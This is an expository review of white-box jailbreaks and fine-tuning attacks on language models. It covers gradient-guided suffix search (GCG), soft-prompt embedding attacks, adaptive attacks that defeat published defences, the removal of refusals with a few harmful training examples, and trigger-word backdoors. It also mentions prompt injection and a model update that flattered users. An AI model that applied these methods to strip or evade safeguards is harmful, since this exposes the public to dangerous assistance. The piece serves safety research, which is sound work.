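# White-box jailbreaks, fine-tuning attacks and the fragility of language model weights

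## Jailbreaks, fine-tuning attacks and access to a model's weights

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train the models they release to decline harmful requests, such as requests for help making a weapon. This trained behaviour is called refusal, and two kinds of attack bypass it. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model comply with a request its developer trained it to refuse, without changing the model. In a fine-tuning attack, the attacker trains the model further, often very briefly, until it no longer refuses.

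Jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks are both easiest for someone who has the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it does with any input. Researchers have offered three explanations that might cover both attacks. The first is that even small changes to the weights do great damage if they are made in certain directions. The second is that safety training changes little beyond the first few words of an answer. The third is that refusal depends on a handful of directions in the model's internal activity, which an attacker can find and remove. These explanations are compatible, at least in outline, and none is settled.

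### From tokens to refusals

Before a model can process text, software splits the text into tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The model's first layer replaces each token with its embedding, a vector that is typically several thousand numbers long. Later layers transform these vectors, and the intermediate results are called activations. *Addition by Subtraction* (Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, 2026) describes the standard design, in which each of these later layers has an attention part, which brings in information from other positions in the text, and a second part that transforms the vector at each position. The model then assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next, P(next token | all tokens so far). Software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, so each new token depends on all the tokens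 before it, including those the model has written.

A model's weights are the adjustable numbers inside its layers. A fairly small current model has eight billion of them. Training sets the weights by reducing a loss, a number that is high when the model does badly. It computes the gradient of the loss, a list with one entry per weight that records how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. It then moves each weight slightly in the direction opposite to the sign of its entry, which lowers the loss, and repeats the process many times.

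The first and longest stage of training uses huge amounts of text, much of it from the web, and some of that text is toxic or dangerous. Refusal comes later. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt. Developers train a second model to predict which answer people prefer, and then train the language model towards answers that score well. A simpler method, direct preference optimisation, works on the pairs themselves. Each training example holds a request x, a preferred answer y_c and a rejected answer y_r, and the loss is the average over examples of

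−log σ( β log [π_θ(y_c | x) / π_ref(y_c | x)] − β log [π_θ(y_r | x) / π_ref(y_r | x)] ).

Here π_θ is the probability under the model being trained, π_ref is the probability under a fixed reference model, σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly the preferences count. For safety training, y_c can be a refusal and y_r a harmful answer. The loss falls as the refusal becomes more likely and the harmful answer less likely, relative to the reference model.

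The formula rewards a change in relative probabilities and does not require the model to lose the knowledge that went into y_r. Such knowledge is hard to remove in any case, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. An attacker who wants the harmful answer usually needs only to shift the probabilities back, without teaching the model anything new.

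### What each kind of access allows

With text-only access, an attacker sends prompts and reads answers. A refusal gives little hint of how close the prompt came to working, so the attacker has to vary the wording and try again, which is often enough. *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a project that found 1,405 jailbreaks among 15,140 collected prompts. The survey also cites a method in which one language model rewrites prompts to jailbreak another, which can succeed in fewer than 20 queries.

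Some providers also return the probabilities of the tokens their model might have written. An attacker can then see whether a new wording makes a compliant answer more likely, even if the model still refuses, and use that probability as a score to guide further attempts. Wu and colleagues count this as white-box access because the probabilities are internal to the model, while Dashtbani and Dmitrienko count it as black-box. Reserving the term "white-box" for access to the weights marks the more important boundary, because output probabilities don't provide gradients or activations.

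Fine-tuning through a provider lets an attacker change a model's weights without seeing them. The customer uploads training examples, and the provider trains a private copy of the model on its own machines for the customer to use. The provider can screen the examples, monitor how the customer uses the copy and shut it down, but closed models are still vulnerable. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment in which Zhan and colleagues removed a closed model's RLHF protections through its fine-tuning interface, and adds that doing this is far cheaper when the weights are public.

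Someone with the full weights can run the model privately and compute gradients with respect to the prompt or the weights. They can read the activations, alter them during a computation, delete individual neurons, or retrain the whole model. They also escape every safeguard outside the model. Developers of closed models filter inputs and outputs, but Casper and colleagues point out that a user who runs an open-weight model can trivially switch such filters off. The only safeguards left are those the developer trained into the weights, and one group undid these in a 70-billion-weight Llama 2 model for under $200 of computing, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*.

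### Open-weight models in 2026

An open-weight model gives this last kind of access to everybody. The term is looser than "open source", which the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says also covers essentials such as code, training data and documentation. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the full recipe for its data. The difference hardly matters to an attacker, who needs only the weights.

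Use of open-weight models grew quickly during 2026. On OpenRouter, which routes developers' requests to models from dozens of companies, they handled 31% of tokens in the first week of December 2025 and 78% in the week of November 23, 2026, according to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026). On a similar service run by Vercel, their share reached 56% in August, according to Kitson's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (2026). Both services' figures cover developers who choose among many models and exclude people who use a chatbot in its maker's own app, so they probably overstate the open-weight share of all AI use. Closed models still received nearly three quarters of spending on OpenRouter.

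Open-weight models are also close to the best available. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* put them less than a year behind the leading closed models, and by September 2026 Mozilla put the gap at about four months. Capability can spread faster than safeguards do. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested a recent Chinese open-weight model that can build working cyberattacks without human help. Using simple techniques, they bypassed its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. They work for Anthropic, which sells competing models, and their tests were simulations.

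A developer who discovers a problem in a closed model can withdraw it. OpenAI did so in April 2025, when it rolled back an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI cannot do this with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which Casper and colleagues found was downloaded more than three million times a month. There is no reliable way to stop people using and sharing the copies they already have. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also treats the spread of released weights as irreversible, and their safeguards as relatively easy to remove.

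People also modify copied weights and publish the results. Hugging Face, a site where people share models, hosts more than three million public models, including over 170,000 derived from Alibaba's Qwen family, according to *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月*, a 2026 article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Most variants are unrelated to attacks, but Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Many would-be attackers can therefore download a model with its safeguards already disabled.

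### One loss and two gradients

A single formula describes what both kinds of attacker want. Let x be the prompt, θ the model's weights, and y a compliant answer to a harmful request. The attacker tries to lower

L(x, θ) = −log p(y | x, θ),

where p(y | x, θ) is the probability that the model answers x with y. The minus sign and the logarithm make the loss large when compliance is unlikely and zero when it is certain. Because the model writes one token at a time, that probability is a product with one factor per token, and the loss is a sum with one term per token. Take a compliant opening of three tokens to which the model gives probabilities of 0.01, 0.9 and 0.9. The opening as a whole then has a probability of 0.0081 and a loss of about 4.8. If an attack raises the first probability to 0.5 and leaves the others alone, the loss drops to 0.9.

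A jailbreak lowers L by changing x with θ fixed. A fine-tuning attack lowers it by changing θ, usually averaged over a set of requests and answers. Someone with the weights can compute a gradient for each, ∇ₓL and ∇_θL, and the same pass backwards through the network's layers can produce both. For small changes δₓ and δ_θ,

L(x + δₓ, θ) ≈ L(x, θ) + ∇ₓL · δₓ

L(x, θ + δ_θ) ≈ L(x, θ) + ∇_θL · δ_θ.

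In either case, the attacker's best change of a given length is directly against the gradient. This lowers the loss by roughly the length of the change times the length of the gradient, so if the gradient is long, even a small change lowers the loss a lot.

The symmetry between changing the prompt and changing the weights has limits. The gradient with respect to x only makes sense if x stands for the prompt's embeddings, which can vary smoothly. Real prompts consist of tokens, and a step against the gradient nearly always produces embeddings that match no token. Attackers who want text therefore use the gradient to choose which token swaps to try, and then test them. Weights can vary smoothly, so an attacker can apply the step directly. The weights also give an attacker far more numbers to adjust. Twenty tokens with embeddings of 4,096 numbers each provide about 82,000, while a model with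 eight billion weights provides about a hundred thousand times as many. Changed weights also affect every later prompt, while a jailbreak affects only the conversations that contain it.

Both attacks lower L by definition, so the shared formula does not establish that a model fragile to one must be fragile to the other. A smooth function of two variables can be steep in one and flat in the other. Determining whether one kind of fragility implies the other takes further argument or measurement.

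### Judging whether an attack worked

A low loss does not guarantee a harmful answer, let alone a useful one. Attackers seldom have the full answer they want, so in practice y is often a few words of agreement. A model can produce those words and then refuse, switch to something harmless, or give wrong instructions. Excessive changes to the weights can also make it write nonsense.

For this reason researchers let the attacked model write its answers and then grade them. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses the usual scheme, in which a judge gives each answer a 0 or a 1 and the model's score is the average over a standard set of requests. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that the model answers under attack. Its reliability depends on the judge. A crude judge searches for stock refusal phrases and counts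 every other answer as a success, even gibberish. A person or another language model can instead read the answer and decide whether it does what the request asked. Even then, graders rarely check whether harmful instructions would work in practice, because doing so would take expert knowledge and might be dangerous. A high success rate is therefore good evidence that the model has stopped refusing harmful requests, but weaker evidence that it has become dangerous.

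A jailbreak success rate can mislead if it is reported without a baseline or the number of attempts. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko count a jailbreak only if the model refuses the original request and answers the altered one. A plain success rate doesn't require the initial refusal, so it needs a baseline, since some models answer a few harmful requests without any attack. The *International AI Safety Report* found that sophisticated attackers could get past safeguards about half the time when they had ten tries. If the tries were independent, a success rate of only 7% on each would produce that result.

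Graded answers also behave differently from the loss. Suppose an attack raises the probability of a compliant opening from 1% to 30%, and the software always picks the most likely token. The loss falls sharply, but the model still refuses, so the judge's verdict stays the same. When Chen and colleagues alter a model's weights, scores based on probabilities change smoothly, while judged answers hold steady at first and then collapse. A model may therefore be robust to a change by one measure but not by the other.

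### Three puzzles

Chen and colleagues begin their paper with three questions, and most attempts at a common explanation address at least one of them. One is why harmless training sometimes weakens refusal. Companies routinely fine-tune models on ordinary tasks, with no harmful requests in the data and no intention of changing the model's safety. In one experiment by Qi and colleagues, one pass through a general set of instructions and answers raised a chat model's rate of harmful responses from 5.5% to 31.8%. The training lowered a loss of the same form as L, but for harmless prompts and answers, and weakened refusal as a side effect.

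A small amount of harmful training can undo a model's safety. Ten examples, each repeated five times, raised GPT-3.5's rate of harmful responses from 1.8% to 88.8%. When Chen and colleagues trained a Qwen model on harmful data for ten steps, its safety collapsed, but its scores in mathematics, coding and general knowledge stayed intact. These results don't support the premise of their question, which is why such training destroys all of a model's capabilities. The narrower and stranger question is why refusal fails long before anything else does.

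Access to gradients only partly explains why white-box jailbreaks are easy. An attacker can use gradients to decide which way to search, but this doesn't explain why a model trained at length to refuse will comply with a request it normally turns down when only a few tokens are changed.

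## Using gradients to find prompts that break refusal

Suppose an attacker tries to turn a model's refusal into compliance by adding a 20-token suffix to a harmful request. If the vocabulary has 150,000 tokens, there are more than 10^103 possible suffixes. There are 20 × 150,000 = 3 million ways to change just one token of an existing suffix, and testing them all would take 3 million runs of the model. An attacker with the weights can use gradients to estimate the effects of all 3 million changes at once.

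### Ranking three million substitutions

The attacker scores a prompt by the loss L, which is low when the model is likely to open its answer with chosen words of agreement. A forward pass through the layers computes L. A backward pass then computes the gradient of L with respect to the embedding at each position. Let gᵢ be the gradient at position i, E_a the embedding of the token currently there, and E_b the embedding of a possible replacement. The estimated effect of the swap is

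change in L ≈ (E_b − E_a) · gᵢ.

The same gᵢ applies to all 150,000 replacements at position i, so the attacker can score them all by multiplying it by the model's table of embeddings. With embeddings of 4,096 numbers, doing this for all 20 positions takes less arithmetic than an eight-billion-weight model needs to process two tokens. The backward pass takes more. *Claudini* (2026), a study of automated attack design, sets its computing budgets using the common approximation that a backward pass takes twice as much computation as a forward pass. Ranking all 3 million substitutions therefore takes about as much computation as three forward passes.

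Papers on these attacks usually describe the calculation in terms of one-hot vectors, which have an entry for every token in the vocabulary, with a 1 for the chosen token and 0 everywhere else. *ADAPT* (2026), which applies the technique to studying a model's internal features, explains that looking up a token in the embedding table has no gradient. Multiplying the table by a one-hot vector gives the same embedding and does have a gradient, so the backward pass can continue to the one-hot vector and produce a gradient value for every possible token.

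The ranking is rough because a gradient describes small changes and a swap is a large one. For example, suppose the loss is 5 − 2t + 3t² along the straight line from the old token's embedding, at t = 0, to the new one's, at t = 1. The slope at the start is −2, so the estimated loss after the swap is 3, down from 5. The actual loss at t = 1 is 6, so the swap raises it. The estimates also assume that the rest of the prompt stays fixed, so two swaps that would each lower the loss alone can raise it together. An attacker therefore treats the ranking as a shortlist, runs the model on some of the candidates, and computes a new gradient after each accepted change.

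### The greedy coordinate gradient method

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, developed this procedure into greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), the method most later work starts from. It begins with an arbitrary suffix. In each round, the software uses the gradient to shortlist replacements for every position, draws 512 single swaps at random from the shortlists, and runs the model to score each resulting prompt exactly. The suffix from the best-scoring prompt is used in the next round. After 500 rounds the search has made 256,000 exact tests, compared with the 1.5 billion needed to test every possible single swap in every round.

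Small details of the search greatly affect its success rate. An older method, AutoPrompt, uses the same gradient as GCG but picks one position before each round and tests swaps only there. Zou and colleagues gave both methods the same number of tests to make a seven-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model print exact harmful strings. AutoPrompt succeeded with 3% of the strings and GCG with 57%. A low success rate can therefore reflect a weak search rather than a robust model.

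The search can also add up the losses for several requests and look for one suffix that lowers the total. Zou and colleagues built such a suffix from 25 harmful requests and tried it on 100 others. It worked on 84% of them with Llama 2 and 98% with Vicuna, an open-weight chat model trained on ChatGPT's outputs. Other researchers have reported lower success rates with GCG. *Sockpuppetting* (2026) lists published rates from 23.7% to 88% against the same Llama 2 model. Part of that spread arises because the rates measure different things. The 88% is for a shared suffix tested on the requests used to build it, while suffixes that Zou and colleagues built for single requests worked only 56% of the time. The random draws in each round also make results vary between runs.

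Suffixes built on open-weight models also worked on closed ones. Zou and colleagues optimised a few suffixes on Vicuna and a similar model, Guanaco, and tried them on 388 harmful requests. The suffix built on both models succeeded on 47.4% of the requests with GPT-3.5, 29.1% with GPT-4 and 1.8% with Claude 2. Counting a request as broken if any of the suffixes worked raised the rates to 86.6%, 46.9% and 2.1%. They suggest that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more vulnerable because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's responses. Running the search for longer eventually made transfer worse, because the suffixes overfitted to the models used to build them.

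Transfer to leading closed models looks much weaker now. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) studied a related attack, prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that a model reads while working for someone else. They optimised text with GCG on a small Qwen model, kept the cases where it had worked, and tried it on seven other models. The text worked 47.5% of the time on the original model and 36% on a Qwen model eight times larger, but only 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and less than 2% on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Making a model act on planted instructions is a different task from breaking its refusals, so we can't attribute the drop since 2023 to better safety training alone. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) reports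 that the direction of transfer also matters, since suffixes built on Llama 3.2 transferred better to the less safety-trained Qwen than Qwen's did to Llama.

Attacks that use a model's weights have kept improving. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) extended GCG to a model with 20 billion weights and found that a model's step-by-step reasoning can be exploited, especially in coding tasks, where harmful intent is harder to spot. *Claudini* gave AI agents a library of 33 published attack methods and had them write better ones. One target was gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model that developers use to screen messages, and an attack succeeded if the model classified a harmful request as safe. On 40 requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons that the agents had not seen, the best existing method succeeded 47.5% of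 the time, while methods from two separate runs of the agents succeeded 75% and 80% of the time. The agents mostly recombined and tuned known techniques, which suggests that those techniques could already have produced much stronger attacks than the published ones.

### Searching without real tokens

Most of the difficulty so far comes from the requirement that the suffix consist of real tokens. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, dropped it. They kept the weights fixed, attached a few extra embedding vectors to the request, and adjusted those vectors directly by the rule

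e ← e − α · sign(∇L),

where e is the block of added vectors, α is the step size, and sign keeps only the plus or minus of each entry in the gradient. Nothing obliges the vectors to match a token or even to stay near one.

This makes the search far easier. The attacker can take small steps, so the gradient's estimate stays accurate, and can change every number in the suffix at once, while GCG changes one token per round. Every real suffix is also a point in embedding space, so the lowest loss over all vectors can't be higher than the lowest loss over real suffixes, and it may be much lower.

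Schwinn and colleagues tested four open-weight models and needed an average of nine steps before a model began to comply, which they reported was four orders of magnitude faster than comparable token attacks. They broke between 99.4% and 100% of requests, depending on the model and the number of vectors, when they counted a request as broken if any attempt during the search got past the refusal. A stricter measure, which counted only the point when the model first produced the target opening, gave 68.5% in one Llama 2 test. They detected refusals by searching for stock phrases and measured toxicity with a separate classifier, but did not check whether the answers were correct.

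They also optimized a single set of vectors for many requests and compared this attack with fine-tuning. Fine-tuning Llama 2 for 50 steps gave a success rate of 88.8% on new requests. The embedding attack matched that after 30 steps, reached 93.6% after 90, and used a quarter of the memory. It needed no examples of harmful answers, only affirmative openings. The comparison covers one way of fine-tuning one model, but it shows that changing the weights does not always take fewer resources than attacking through the embeddings.

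Only a person running the model can use this attack, because a hosted chatbot accepts only text and no text produces an arbitrary vector. Converting the optimised vectors into the nearest tokens usually stops the attack from working. Zou and colleagues tried two methods, PEZ and GBDA, that optimise in a continuous space and then convert the result into tokens, and neither made Vicuna or Llama 2 print any of the exact strings. This problem is becoming less severe, though. The best method that Claude designed in *Claudini* for forcing a model to print random tokens is based on ADC, which starts with mixtures of tokens and gradually narrows each mixture to one. It produces ordinary tokens, which an attacker can at least try on a closed model.

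### Defences against attackers who adapt

Developers have tried many defences against malicious prompts, and most looked effective when first published. The usual test replays old attacks or runs a standard method such as GCG without adapting it to the defence. An adaptive attacker instead studies the defence and designs an attack to get round it.

Testing a filter only with attacks that ignore it can make it look more effective than it is. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used a stronger variant of GCG to attack Llama 3 behind a filter that rejects improbable text, with 50 harmful requests. When they optimised the suffix against the model alone, 8% of attacks succeeded. When they optimised it against the model and filter together, with the same budget of 100 rounds, 88% did. Allowing up to 500 rounds raised the figure to 99.3%.

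They then ran the full attack on three models with four deterministic defences, including this filter and a prompt that reminds the model to be safe. No refusals survived in 11 of the 12 combinations, and 2% survived in the other. The judge was crude and only checked for refusal phrases.

Defences that randomly alter the prompt before the model reads it held up better, preserving between 62% and 88% of refusals. Chen and colleagues doubt that these defences are as strong as those figures suggest. Randomness makes the loss vary between tests, so the search can miss a suffix that works. A failed attack only sets an upper limit on robustness, so they also calculated a lower limit using randomised smoothing, which averages a model's output over many random alterations. For a GPT-4o detector that classifies prompts as harmful or harmless, they could guarantee that the averaged output would stay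 the same if about two tokens anywhere in the prompt were changed. For a Llama 3 detector facing an attacker who can change only the suffix, the average guarantee was about six tokens. The attack used 20 tokens, so there is a wide range of attack sizes for which robustness remains unknown.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences, choosing for each whichever of four approaches seemed most promising: gradients, reinforcement learning, an automated search in which a language model rewrites prompts, or a competition with more than 500 human participants. For most of the defences, the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The success rate against Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, rose from 2% with a standard set of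 attacks to 96%. PIGuard, the most resistant detector, let through 71% of attacks.

Ten of those defences target prompt injection, and only two target jailbreaks. One of the two, RPO, adds a protective prompt found by gradient search. Reinforcement learning and the original form of GCG both defeated it, with success rates of 98% and 96%. The other, Circuit Breakers, trains a model to resist harmful requests, and reinforcement learning defeated it every time. Nasr and colleagues deliberately ignored the resources their attacks required, so their results apply to a well-resourced attacker and overstate the danger from a casual one. They still recommend detectors, which need few resources, for stopping unsophisticated attempts.

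Gradient methods have since caught up on at least one of these defences. *Claudini*'s agents developed their attacks on other models, and the best of those attacks made the 70-billion-weight Meta-SecAlign print a specified word in all 50 test cases. The best existing method succeeded in 82% of cases after extensive tuning. Making a model print one word is easier than making it carry out a malicious task, but the defence's designers had trained this model to ignore such instructions.

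### What gradients contribute

Gradient attacks arguably matter less than their success rates suggest. They are slow. In Hofer and colleagues' tests, a single GCG run took about an hour and a half on a high-end chip, and a run meant to cover many tasks took about 22 hours. The attacks also tend to produce strings of unrelated word fragments that a filter or a person would notice, and they barely transfer to the newest closed models.

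This objection is largely right for closed models. Someone attacking GPT-5 today would do better with readable prompts. The objection is much weaker for open-weight models, because the attacker runs the target model and doesn't need the prompt to transfer. Nobody else sees the prompt, and an attacker who finds GCG too slow can optimise embeddings instead. Hours of computing are also a weak barrier when one suffix can work on many requests. Unreadable text is less of a handicap than it seems, since Chen and colleagues got past the filter designed to catch it.

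It is unclear how much the gradients contribute to GCG's success. Hofer and colleagues replaced its gradient-based shortlist with random swaps and kept everything else the same. The random version succeeded about 33% of the time and the gradient version about 25%. They also note that RAILS, another method without gradients, has matched gradient-based jailbreaks. Chen and colleagues found a larger gap in the same direction, with success rates of 88% without gradients and 42.7% with them. However, their three gradient runs scored 42%, 82% and 4%, so the average is very uncertain. Their target also included a filter, which a gradient can represent badly. A misleading shortlist can be worse than none because it keeps sending the search back to the same poor candidates.

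In *Claudini*'s benchmark, by contrast, gradients helped a great deal. Each method had to make a model print ten random tokens, using the same computing budget. GCG's average loss across five models was 4.43 (lower is better), while the four methods without gradients scored between 10.5 and 15.7, including RAILS at 13.0.

These results may be compatible, because few suffixes will make a model produce a specific string of random tokens, and finding one takes a well-guided search. Breaking a refusal only requires the model to start complying, which many suffixes might achieve, so a random search that tests hundreds of swaps per round can find one. If so, much of the benefit of having the weights comes from being able to score any number of prompts exactly and privately. Gradients are indispensable only for the embedding attack, which has no separate candidates to test.

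The success of readable prompts is further evidence that the weakness doesn't depend on gradients. Hofer and colleagues compared GCG with TAP, in which one language model writes attacks, a second grades them, and the first tries again. On the small Qwen model, TAP succeeded 45.2% of the time with GPT-5 writing the attacks, compared with 24.1% for GCG. When the smaller GPT-5-mini wrote them, TAP's success rate fell to 10.7%. On a subset of Nasr and colleagues' tests, human competitors collectively beat every defence, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time. That comparison is uneven, because hundreds of people were competing for prizes and the search was a single program. Wording matters even for GCG attacks. When some of these failed on GPT-3.5 in 2023, a member of Zou's team spent up to 30 seconds rewording the readable part of each prompt and got nearly all of them to work.

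Resistance to one kind of attack also may not carry over to another. Wu and colleagues ran seven attack methods on 510 harmful behaviours and found that DeepSeek's models partly resisted automated, optimised attacks but were more vulnerable than GPT-4 Turbo to prompts written by hand. Many successful prompts use ordinary persuasion, such as a request for help with a spy novel or a message that poses as an administrator's order. An explanation of jailbreaks based only on steep gradients in input space would also have to account for these prompts.

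## Changing the weights by harmful training, harmless training and direct edits

Changing a model's weights can remove its refusals. An attacker can train the model on harmful requests paired with compliant answers. A customer with no bad intentions can accidentally weaken refusal by training it on harmless data. Someone can also edit selected weights directly, without further training. Harmful training is the most reliable method, while researchers disagree about how much of the damage from harmless training is unavoidable. Direct edits are less common in practice, but they give the clearest evidence of how much of the network is needed for refusal.

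### Ten harmful examples

In the best-known demonstration, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (October 2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues attacked the chat models Llama-2-7B-Chat, whose weights they had, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they could train only by uploading examples to OpenAI. They trained each model for five epochs (passes through the data) on 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests with harmful answers, taken from an existing collection.

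They then tested the models on 330 harmful requests, covering 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 graded each answer from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate was the share of answers that received a 5. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples cost less than $0.20 and raised its rate to 88.8%. Training Llama 2 on ten examples took only five updates of the weights and raised its rate from 0.3% to 50%. With 100 examples, the rates were 91.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 80% for Llama 2. None of the test requests appeared in the training data, so the models had not simply memorised the harmful answers they were trained on.

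Qi and colleagues also built an attack with no harmful content in its training data. They wrote ten conversations in which the model adopts a completely obedient persona and agrees to harmless requests. Neither OpenAI's moderation filter nor the GPT-4 judge flagged any of them. Training on these conversations raised the harmfulness rate from zero to 87.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 72.1% for Llama 2. At test time each request addressed the persona by name, so the attack combined changed weights with a special prompt. The prompt alone did not work on the original models.

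A provider that controls the training can limit the damage by adding examples of refusals. When Qi and colleagues mixed 100 of these with the 100 harmful examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate was 23% instead of 91.8%. An attacker with the weights can leave the refusals out. Testing a model after training can also miss harmful behavior. In another experiment, the researchers attached trigger words to the harmful examples and mixed in ordinary refusals. The resulting model gave harmful answers to 4.2% of requests without the trigger and 63.3% of requests with it.

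### Fine-tuning compared with other methods

Most early papers on these attacks used their own test questions and judges, so their success rates are hard to compare. Gong, Ran and colleagues ran several attacks under the same conditions in *Safety Misalignment Against Large Language Models*, presented at a security conference in February 2025. They used 50 harmful questions, a classifier to judge the answers, and three benchmarks to check whether the models could still do ordinary tasks.

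Besides fine-tuning, Gong and colleagues tried model editing and replacing the system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation), which anyone running an open-weight model can do. Editing methods locate the weights that link a certain input to a certain output and rewrite them to produce a different output. Researchers developed these methods to correct individual facts, but Gong and colleagues used them to replace refusals with harmful answers. They also designed a form of fine-tuning that needs harmful requests but no harmful answers. It trains the model until its activations for harmful requests resemble those for harmless ones.

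The table gives attack success rates for three of the models they tested.

| Attack | Llama-2-13B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 6.0% | 30.0% |
| Changed system prompt | 0.0% | 17.3% | 25.3% |
| Model editing | 64.7% | 54.7% | 74.0% |
| Fine-tuning without harmful answers | 82.7% | 68.0% | 69.3% |
| Fine-tuning with harmful answers | 89.3% | 86.0% | 80.0% |

Fine-tuning on harmful answers worked best on all three models, and average accuracy on the ordinary benchmarks fell by at most 2.2 percentage points. Changing the system prompt did little, which suggests that these models' refusals are in the weights. Model editing was less dependable than the table implies. On two other models, Beaver and Mistral, it did not increase harmful answers much and often damaged ordinary abilities.

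When a model is fine-tuned on only ten harmful examples, the attack's success depends heavily on which examples are chosen. Gong and colleagues used LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a much smaller set of numbers to add to them. Ten examples from one harmful dataset raised the attack success rate against the seven-billion-weight Llama 2 by 89 percentage points, while ten from another raised it by only 6. Choosing ten examples from the weaker dataset that all the target models had refused raised it by 47 points, though the increase varied widely between runs. Refused examples may be more effective because answers the model would normally refuse to give have a higher loss and produce a larger gradient. If the model already gives an answer readily, the loss for that answer is low and training on it changes the weights very little.

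The training examples do not have to cover the topics an attacker cares about. After Llama 2 was trained on ten examples about illegal activity, the attack success rate on questions about other topics rose by 61 points. This fits the view that fine-tuning turns off a general behaviour and does not have to teach the model each kind of harmful answer separately.

### Willingness and capability

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) split this into two tasks: removing the model's refusals and making it better at biology and hacking. The second task matters because a model that never refuses is still limited by its abilities.

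Reinforcement learning that rewarded compliance with unsafe requests reduced refusals of such requests to nearly 0%, while the model kept its score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science.

Adding capability took far more work. The researchers assumed an attacker with technical expertise, specialised data and a computing budget of more than a million dollars. For biology, they trained the model on several collections of expert questions and taught it to use a web browser while solving problems. The resulting model did slightly better than OpenAI's o3, then one of the company's leading closed models, on one of four internal biology tests and worse on the other three. It fell short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, despite training aimed at that skill.

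On one of those tests, a set of long-form questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After the training it scored above the human experts. Much of that rise came from the end of the refusals, so it overstates how much capability the training added. The other three tests rarely triggered refusals even before the training, so changes in their scores are a better measure of added capability.

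OpenAI used these results to support its decision to release the model, so it had an interest in the outcome. One comparison did work against the case for release, because OpenAI gave gpt-oss extra training and browsing tools that it did not give to most of the rival open-weight models. The study's reassuring findings concern the abilities of one 2025 model and will not carry over to stronger models, but refusals will probably still be easy to remove. An attacker may not need the expensive second step with a model that can already build working cyberattacks, like the one Fasano and colleagues tested in 2026.

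### Does harmless training have to weaken refusal?

Qi and colleagues raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate to 31.8% by training it on Alpaca, a widely used harmless dataset. The same training raised Llama 2's rate from 0.3% to 16.1%. Dolly, a similar dataset, raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate to 23.9% and Llama 2's to 12.1%. The researchers used Meta's recommended settings for Llama 2, and found that larger training steps and smaller batches of examples generally did more damage.

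Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, argue that poorly chosen training settings cause much of this loss. They fine-tuned the same Llama 2 model on the same datasets while varying the size of each step, the number of examples averaged per step and the length of training. After training on Dolly with their initial settings, the model complied with 15.96% of harmful requests. Better settings cut this to 4.62% and slightly raised the model's score on a test of general helpfulness. For Alpaca, the rate fell from 18.46% to 8.08%, with a small loss of helpfulness. The data also matter, since training on ORCA caused almost no harmful answers even before the settings were tuned.

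They reduced the rates further, to about 3% for both datasets, by keeping a running average of the weights during training:

θ_avg ← η θ_avg + (1 − η) θ.

Here θ is the current set of weights and η sets how much of the old average to keep. The average seems more likely to preserve safety by smoothing out erratic updates than by retaining the original model's weights, which is the explanation Kim and colleagues suggest. After t steps, the original weights' share of the average is only ηᵗ. At η = 0.25, the value they found best, that is about one part in a million after ten steps.

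The improvement was much smaller on a collection of jailbreak prompts. Better settings lowered the fine-tuned Llama 2's rate of harmful answers only from 57.5% to 48.9%, and averaging lowered it to 37.3%. Some of that weakness may predate the fine-tuning, since many models that refuse plain requests fail against jailbreaks. Even so, a developer who tested only plain requests would greatly overestimate the model's safety.

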